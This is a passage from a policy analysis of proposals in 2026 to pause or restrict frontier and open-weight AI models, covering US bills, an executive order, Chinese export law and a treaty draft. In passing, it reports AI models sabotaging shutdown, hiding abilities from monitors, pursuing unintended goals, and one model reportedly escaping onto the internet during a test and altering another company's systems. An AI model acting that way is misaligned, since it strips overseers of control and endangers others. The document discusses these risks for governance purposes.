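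The committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, and reviewed records of how companies had evaluated the models. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with agencies and academics. This is good evidence about why particular companies chose Chinese models, but evidence from three companies can't show how common the practice is. Cotton cites an estimate that nearly 80% of US start-ups build on Chinese models, but that figure would be hard to establish if so much of the use is untraceable.

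The chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. They expect models to be harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and put it in other products. They also warn that replacing a model can take months. A sudden ban on use would therefore impose large costs on businesses that had done nothing dangerous, while a ban on new models would not affect their existing products.

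The chairmen write that anyone can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computation. They also cite reports that attackers used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. If those reports are accurate, criminals are already using open models in serious attacks, although the tool built around a model can contribute as much to an attack as the model does.

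Their recommendations fall under five headings:

- build an American alternative
- find out which models are running
- share information on threats and strengthen defences
- impose costs on illicit extraction from American models
- set lasting rules and work with allies.

The Record reported that the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The second recommendation is the most useful for a pause, because officials can't order companies to stop using a model unless somebody knows where it is.

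The software industry again argued for access to open-weight models, with the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urging lawmakers by 2 December to preserve it. The group said companies in many sectors benefit from the models, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A narrow contracting ban would leave most of that access intact. Congress has also considered milder legislation, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*).

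### What Beijing could order

Only China's government can directly order the developer in case D to keep its weights private. Uren wrote in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. The House committees' report also mentions reports that Beijing had considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models, but neither source describes a rule in force.

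China has at least two laws it could use to restrict open-weight releases. Under one, it keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok, Beijing added content-recommendation technology to the catalogue, which gave it a say over the deal. It could also add model weights. China's Export Control Law of 2020 may be even better suited to a pause, because it lets the government put temporary controls of up to two years on goods and technologies that aren't on its control list.

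Beijing also already checks models before launch. According to Just Security, a company must submit its model to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. These checks focus on political and other content, and the rules cover only services offered in China, not files that a company posts for foreigners. But the regulator already deals with the developers, so the government could add a test of hacking ability without building a new system.

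It is less certain whether Beijing wants to restrict open-weight releases. According to the House committees, China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Companies also have their own reasons to publish. Z.ai's director of product, Zixuan Li, said in November 2025 that it was necessary to be open "for people to use our models." Uren expects Beijing to become less comfortable with open releases as the models get better at hacking, since anyone can use them against Chinese targets too. A compromise would be to let developers publish ordinary models and hold back the most capable.

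An export control of that kind would keep new weights from criminals and fine-tuners abroad, but it wouldn't be a pause, because Chinese companies could keep training models and the Chinese army and security services could use them. Amodei most fears a powerful model that a company trains in secret and gives only to that army and those services.

Chinese developers also have some power over foreign users through their licences. Seth Hays, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, wants governments to watch for developers abusing licence terms against users who rely on their models. A developer could also use licence terms to forbid foreigners to fine-tune a dangerous model. It would have to sue them to enforce the ban, and the model files would keep working in the meantime.

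### Whether restriction only moves the risk

Critics of a US ban argue that it would move the risk elsewhere without reducing it. Tony Peng made this objection to bans on published weights in general. ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) applies it to a ban on K3 and adds that a ban would undo progress in safety talks with Beijing.

Restrictions on American models could have a similar effect. According to a U.S. Senate letter (2026) from August, the administration's unpredictable treatment of US models gives companies more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight ones. When Washington shut off Fable 5 in June, a customer worried about losing access again could have protected itself by downloading GLM-5.2.

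The argument is strong against a ban on models that are already public, but weaker against delaying a new release. If case A's model were well ahead of every Chinese open model, a delay would keep its abilities off the internet until a Chinese developer caught up.

Just Security's alternative would allow any model, Chinese or American, into the US market once it passes tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. China would have little basis for calling this unfair, since it screens foreign models itself. Z.ai and Moonshot might accept testing to keep American customers for their hosted services. A developer that earned little in the United States could skip the tests and publish its model anyway. The model would still be free to download, even though it was kept off the US market.

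A more complete answer would need Beijing's help. Amodei writes that testing has to be global to be effective, which means the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. Just Security suggested using a US-Chinese dialogue on AI, planned for September 2026, to invite China to help create a neutral international testing agency. The two governments reached a narrow agreement on AI in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

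Biological weapons are the most likely subject for a new agreement between the US and China. An engineered virus would spread to both countries, and neither has much to gain from letting outsiders make one. An agreement on hacking would be harder to reach, because the two governments hack each other and will want to keep their best tools. But they could keep those tools and still agree not to let companies publish them, since each has reason to fear criminals using the other's models.

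An agreement to delay publication would also be much easier to check than an agreement to stop training, because training can happen in a closed data centre. Publication is visible to everyone, so each government would know within hours if the other had let a developer break the deal, but by then the weights would be permanently public.

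## Bills and draft treaties that would let governments order a halt, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, a group of safety researchers drafted an international agreement to halt large training runs everywhere. In June 2026, President Trump set up a US process for examining new models before release, which developers join voluntarily. Members of Congress have since proposed several bills that would let the government order a developer to stop.

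### The voluntary review

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. The order directs officials to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability and choose a threshold score. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.

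The threshold depends on what a model can do, not how much computation it took, so it could cover an efficient model like the one in case A. But the developer can refuse to take part, or publish the weights while the tests are running. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance for the "publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

The order doesn't mention open-weight models, but the framework officials wrote to carry it out reportedly excludes them. The White House said it had finished the framework by the August deadline but wouldn't disclose the contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). People briefed at the White House on 4 August told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as closed-source and places no restrictions on open models after release (*Inside Trump's AI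 framework*, 2026). Mitchell's own sources told her that the framework left out open models but that officials were considering adding them (*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026). Both accounts rely on unnamed people describing a secret document, but they agree, so the exclusion is probably real.

The framework is less clear about a model that a company plans to publish but hasn't yet. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should excuse it from testing. If anything, the plan is a reason to test more carefully, because Meta won't be able to withdraw the model once it is published.

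Testers can measure what an open model is able to do without its safeguards, so testing is useful even if anyone can strip them out. The ease of removing safeguards is a good argument against relying on them, though people often use it to argue that testing is pointless.

The framework would do little about case D because it depends on developers choosing to cooperate. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

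### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a compulsory alternative in the U.S. Congress, H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at market prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Homeland Security Department, would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year. Case A's training cost about $69 million, so its developer would be exempt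 unless CISA lowered the $100 million threshold.

The secretary could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million of damage
- a model hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system
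- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. The secretary therefore could not act on a laboratory's discovery that its model has become dangerous, like OpenAI's finding about Astra. The bill provides for an emergency halt after something has gone wrong, whereas a triggered pause would start before that.

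The sponsors present the bill as a response to two events of the summer, the hack of Hugging Face and the export-control order that shut down Anthropic's models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill's text doesn't fit either event well. OpenAI said the hack occurred during an internal evaluation (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026), so the company could argue that the testing exception applied. The government could answer that an attack on another company is no longer a test. The bill also covers only systems that a company already offers to others, and one of the models involved in the hack was unreleased. In Anthropic's case, somebody had found a way past a model's safeguards, which isn't on the bill's list of incidents.

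After an incident, the bill would let the secretary order the company to take proportionate action, such as stopping the model from running, cutting off all users, suspending particular accounts or shutting the system down. The company would have to preserve the weights and tell users about the order.

The secretary could issue the order without prior notice, and it would have no expiry date. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but asking wouldn't suspend the order. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would automatically fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Fines could reach $20 million a day for disobeying an order and $2 million a day for other violations.

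### What a shutdown duty means for published weights

A company that published weights but offered no hosted version would probably fall outside the bill. Downloading a file isn't much like using a hosted service, and a developer that gives its model away may not earn $500 million from it. The bill also exempts anyone who offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

A company that both hosts a model and publishes its weights would find compliance harder, because it could shut down its own servers but not anyone else's. The final version of California's SB 1047 limited its shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controlled. H.R. 9917 has no such limit. It requires a company to be able to stop a system "of such covered entity", which could be read to include every copy of the company's model. CISA would probably settle this in its rules, because it must consider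 how companies make weights available. If it adopted the strict reading, no covered company could lawfully publish a large model's weights, although the bill does not address whether such a ban would be desirable.

A cloud company that earned enough from hosting someone else's open model would also qualify as a covered company under the bill. After an incident, the secretary could order it to stop running the model. Such an order would be useful for a trillion-parameter model that few people can run at home.

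An order might be able to stop a first release of weights if a hosted model had already caused an incident and its developer was about to publish its weights. The secretary could argue that withholding them was a proportionate response. The list of measures isn't exhaustive, though everything on it concerns a model already running. The secretary couldn't use one company's incident to restrict a rival's model. The bill doesn't mention fine-tuning, so the start-up in case B and the firm in case C could carry on.

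### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a broader bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on the same day, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. The bill would require safety plans, audits and incident reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Section 8, the part most relevant to a pause, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

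That means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. A model could qualify if it gives people help with a cyber weapon that isn't publicly available, carries out attacks by itself, or escapes its developer's control.

The bill also addresses a problem with NTIA's marginal-risk test, under which each open release weakens the case against the next. A developer could defend its model by showing that sources such as textbooks or websites already provided the same information, but other general-purpose AI models wouldn't count as sources.

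An order would go through up to three stages:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too close. The order lasts up to 45 days.
2. The secretary makes a written finding, with facts and reasons, and issues a final order lasting 90 days. If the developer has asked for a hearing, the secretary must decide the outcome first, within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
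3. The secretary can renew the order for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

The first two stages add up to about four and a half months. That is near the low end of AISI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones on cyber skills, so the secretary would probably have to renew an order at least once to cover the whole gap.

Publishing weights clearly counts as deployment, which the bill defines as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy. An order can apply only to particular "channels of access", so the secretary could forbid a developer from publishing the weights but let it keep a hosted version online. This restriction would be easier to defend than a complete ban.

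The order could still face a First Amendment challenge as a prior restraint. The bill puts the burden of proof on the government at the hearing and sets deadlines, as the Supreme Court's licensing cases require. But no court could review a provisional order until the final order was issued, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A developer might have to wait 45 days to bring an ordinary court challenge, a long time under cases that require prompt access to a judge. Congress could reduce the risk by letting a court immediately review orders that block publication.

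Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. These penalties are much stronger deterrents than California's $1 million fines.

### Which models and people an order would cover

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of these bills with a published text that names fine-tuned models. Unless it stated otherwise, an order under the act would extend to any model made by altering the restricted model's weights, including by fine-tuning, compression or merging. It would also extend to later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, which would cover distillation.

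The bill is much narrower about whom an order binds. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. A host that had agreed to distribute the weights would have to stop once it knew about the order. A fine-tuner who had downloaded the model earlier and had no connection with the developer would probably not be bound, even though the altered model was on the list. The secretary could issue a separate order only if the fine-tuner was a "frontier developer", which requires training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

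As under SB 53, someone who slightly alters a huge public model probably wouldn't count as a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have trained a model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold.

None of the cases of known size reaches 10^26, and most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models would also fall outside section 8. Worse, the bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, even though training is becoming more efficient. Also covering models that exceed a set score on a hacking test would solve this without bringing in additional harmless models.

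Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use a secret export letter for that purpose, as it did with Anthropic in June. But the rule applies only to models above the threshold, so Commerce could still use these letters, which are less predictable than Section 8, for smaller models such as the one in case A.

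The discovery of a danger in one developer's model could lead to an order fairly quickly. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside evaluators, who must tell the secretary within 72 hours if they conclude that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But each order would have to name a developer and a model and explain the danger, so the secretary would need separate findings about every comparable model to pause the industry, much as the European Commission would under the AI Act.

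### The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

Senate majority leader John Thune worked on a bill with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Reuters learned from two Senate aides and others close to the talks. Under the bill, developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

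A power to block releases is closer to what case A needs than a power to shut down running models. But by mid-September the senators were still discussing how much power to give the government and who should run the safety tests. The bill would apply to the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. If the final text defined those models relative to the leading ones, as the EU does, the bill might not cover an open-weight developer a few months behind.

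In June, Anthropic published a policy framework asking for governments to be able to block dangerous AI deployments (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would require the government to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model. Safety advocates thought this weaker than the main bill already in Congress.

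Under Anthropic's approach, a judge would decide before a restriction took effect. This would be slower than the FRONTIER Act, which lets the secretary act first and justify the order later. A few days in court might not matter much for a hosted model, but the developer of an open model could upload the files while the judge was still reading the evidence, unless the court issued a temporary order at once. However, having a judge decide first would make Anthropic's approach the hardest of these designs to attack as a prior restraint. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the secretary hold back a release for a few days while a court considers the case.

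### Two House plans from November

On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety plans and incident reports, bring in outside checks, and create what Jacobs calls "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer said they were still asking experts for advice on the text.

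On the same day, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Congress is therefore unlikely to vote on the July version.

This "serious and immediate danger" test and the FRONTIER Act's "imminent" risk test could both be hard to apply to open weights. When a developer is about to publish a dangerous model, the harm may be months away, but the last chance to prevent it is before release. A court could easily decide that such a harm was not imminent. The drafters could avoid this problem by stating that the risk from an irreversible release counts as imminent when the release itself is near.

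### Whether states could still act

The bills also differ on state laws such as California's SB 53. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published an earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. In 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws (eWeek, *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, 2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI, a legal research group, opposed the June draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

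The FRONTIER Act is narrower and would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosing catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Emergency shutdowns aren't among the three areas, so California might still be able to adopt the shutdown power that Newsom recommended. It probably couldn't adopt his compulsory independent tests, even though they could provide the evidence for a shutdown.

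The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said its wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The SAFE AI Act would set a minimum and let states go further. In September, a coalition of safety and consumer groups asked the Senate for a minimum of this kind in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition also wanted the government, rather than companies, to write binding safety standards.

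A single federal power to order a pause would be simpler than 50 state powers, but only if it existed and officials were willing to use it. Overriding state laws before then would leave a gap in which neither the states nor the federal government could be counted on to order a pause.

### An agreement to halt training everywhere

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop the development of AI far more capable than people until it could proceed safely. The limits would apply to everyone from the start, without waiting for a developer to report a danger.

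The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training, including fine-tuning, above 10^23 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance. The lower limit for post-training is necessary because people could otherwise keep improving existing powerful models without training a new one.

| Case | Computation (FLOP) | Limit (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
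| A: training a new model | 5×10^25 | 10^24 | 50 times above |
| B: small fine-tune | 4.2×10^19 | 10^23 | About 2,400 times below |
| C: large fine-tune | 4×10^24 | 10^23 | 40 times above |

The start-up in case B wouldn't even have to report its run. The firm in case C would be far over the limit. That limit is about 20 times stricter than the EU's one-third threshold for the 70-billion-parameter model.

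Even this limit would allow some worrying changes. The $87,000 of extra training discussed earlier comes to 6.3×10^22 FLOP, so a developer could go ahead with it but would probably have to report it.

These limits apply to training, so they would restrict releases mainly by preventing dangerous new models from being trained. They wouldn't by themselves stop the developer in case A from uploading a model it finished before the agreement began. Governments would also need a rule on publication, because a released model gives everyone a better starting point for fine-tuning that stays below the limit.

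To check compliance, governments would track AI chips and move any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a monitored facility. Inspectors would verify what the chips were being used for, with help from whistleblowers and national intelligence services. Case B's eight rented chips are below the 16-chip threshold, although the cloud provider's data centre would be well above it.

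A group that hid 16 chips, each performing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, would take about six months to reach the fine-tuning limit and nearly five years to reach the limit for a new model. Hiding a large training run would be hard, but inspectors could miss a small fine-tune on a few private machines.

The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. In the United States, this ban would face stronger First Amendment objections than a limit on computation, and a treaty can't override the Bill of Rights. The drafters accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. They also warn that better training methods could weaken its limits. Anthropic's disclosures about its 2026 models suggest this is already happening.

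### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Release or training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | Nobody, since developers volunteer | Review before release | Not mentioned |
| AI Kill Switch Act | One company, after an incident | Mainly models already running | Not mentioned |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | One developer and those working with it | Release, training and internal use | Covers fine-tuned models but not independent fine-tuners |
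| Senate draft, as reported | The developer of an unsafe model | Release | No text published |
| 2025 draft agreement | Everyone in the countries that join | Training | Its own limit of 10^23 FLOP |

The FRONTIER Act's procedure would be the most useful to a government in case A, provided that Congress replaced the act's computation threshold with a test of what models can do. In case C, only the draft agreement sets a limit that the firm would break. Neither the draft agreement nor any of the American proposals would stop the start-up in case B, whatever it was training its model to do.

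### Objections and sponsors' replies

Critics disagree about whether the emergency powers would be too easy or too hard to use. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, objects that the California and federal proposals assume somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe. That criticism of the FRONTIER Act is fair, because the bill doesn't require Commerce to publish any test methods, though the secretary must apply any it has already published. A LessWrong commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, makes the opposite complaint, that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

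Secrecy around the voluntary review creates similar worries. Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the program works. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards, its legal authority and how a company could appeal (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators argued that predictable oversight needs a statute.

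The bills' sponsors and supporters answer that the bills are limited and would help the industry. Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act concentrates on the largest developers and most advanced models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the Kill Switch Act, compares shutdown systems to the brakes that let cars go fast. The comparison works only for hosted models, which customers may trust more if the maker can stop them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't shut down the copies other people run.

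### Congress in December 2026

None of these bills had become law by early December. The Senate bill seemed closest in September, when *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. Newsquawk later relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the deal on hold.

Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both houses in November, and the law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to put AI at the top of its agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Trump could still veto any bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. He rejected compulsory licensing in his June order.

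If a danger emerged before then, Congress could pass an emergency power separately from the rest. Most of the FRONTIER Act depends on regulations that would take at least several months to write, but section 8 has no delayed start date, so the Commerce Secretary could issue an order on the day the president signed it.
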